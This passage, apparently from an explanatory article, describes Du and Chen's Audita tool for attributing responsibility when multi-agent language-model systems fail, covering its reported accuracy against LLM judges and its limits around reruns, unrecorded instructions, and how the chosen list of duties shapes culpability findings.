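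Du and Chen tried this on groups of language models solving school mathematics problems. In at least 95% of the failures, the model that made the mistake shared responsibility with the model that combined the answers, which could have caught it. A language model acting as a judge, which had to name a single culprit, had an average error of 0.589, compared with 0.159 for the version of Audita meant for real use. In 300 simulated accidents without a culprit, Audita blamed nobody, while the judges always blamed someone. The comparison favours Audita somewhat, because the correct answers came from the theory of responsibility it uses. Still, a tool that can report that nobody was at fault would be valuable to anyone in the chemist's position.

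The guarantees depend on investigators being able to rerun the system exactly, on all influence passing through the recorded messages, and on nobody stealing a signing key. A laboratory that rents a model over the internet usually can't rerun it exactly, so its reruns yield only statistical evidence. If the director gives the chemist an instruction in the corridor, the recorded messages won't include it. A signature proves that the chemist approved a plan, but not that she read it. An investigator would also want to know how long she had the plan open, how many other plans were waiting, and whether she had the power to stop the agent.

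Du and Chen present the report as an input to legal judgment, not a division of liability. That caution is necessary because when they kept the causal facts fixed and changed only the list of duties, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. If the laboratory's list required someone to read the log every evening but didn't mention backups, Audita would find that the chemist had done her duty and that nobody had breached a duty by failing to keep a backup. A laboratory that writes its own list therefore has a reason to leave out the expensive duties.
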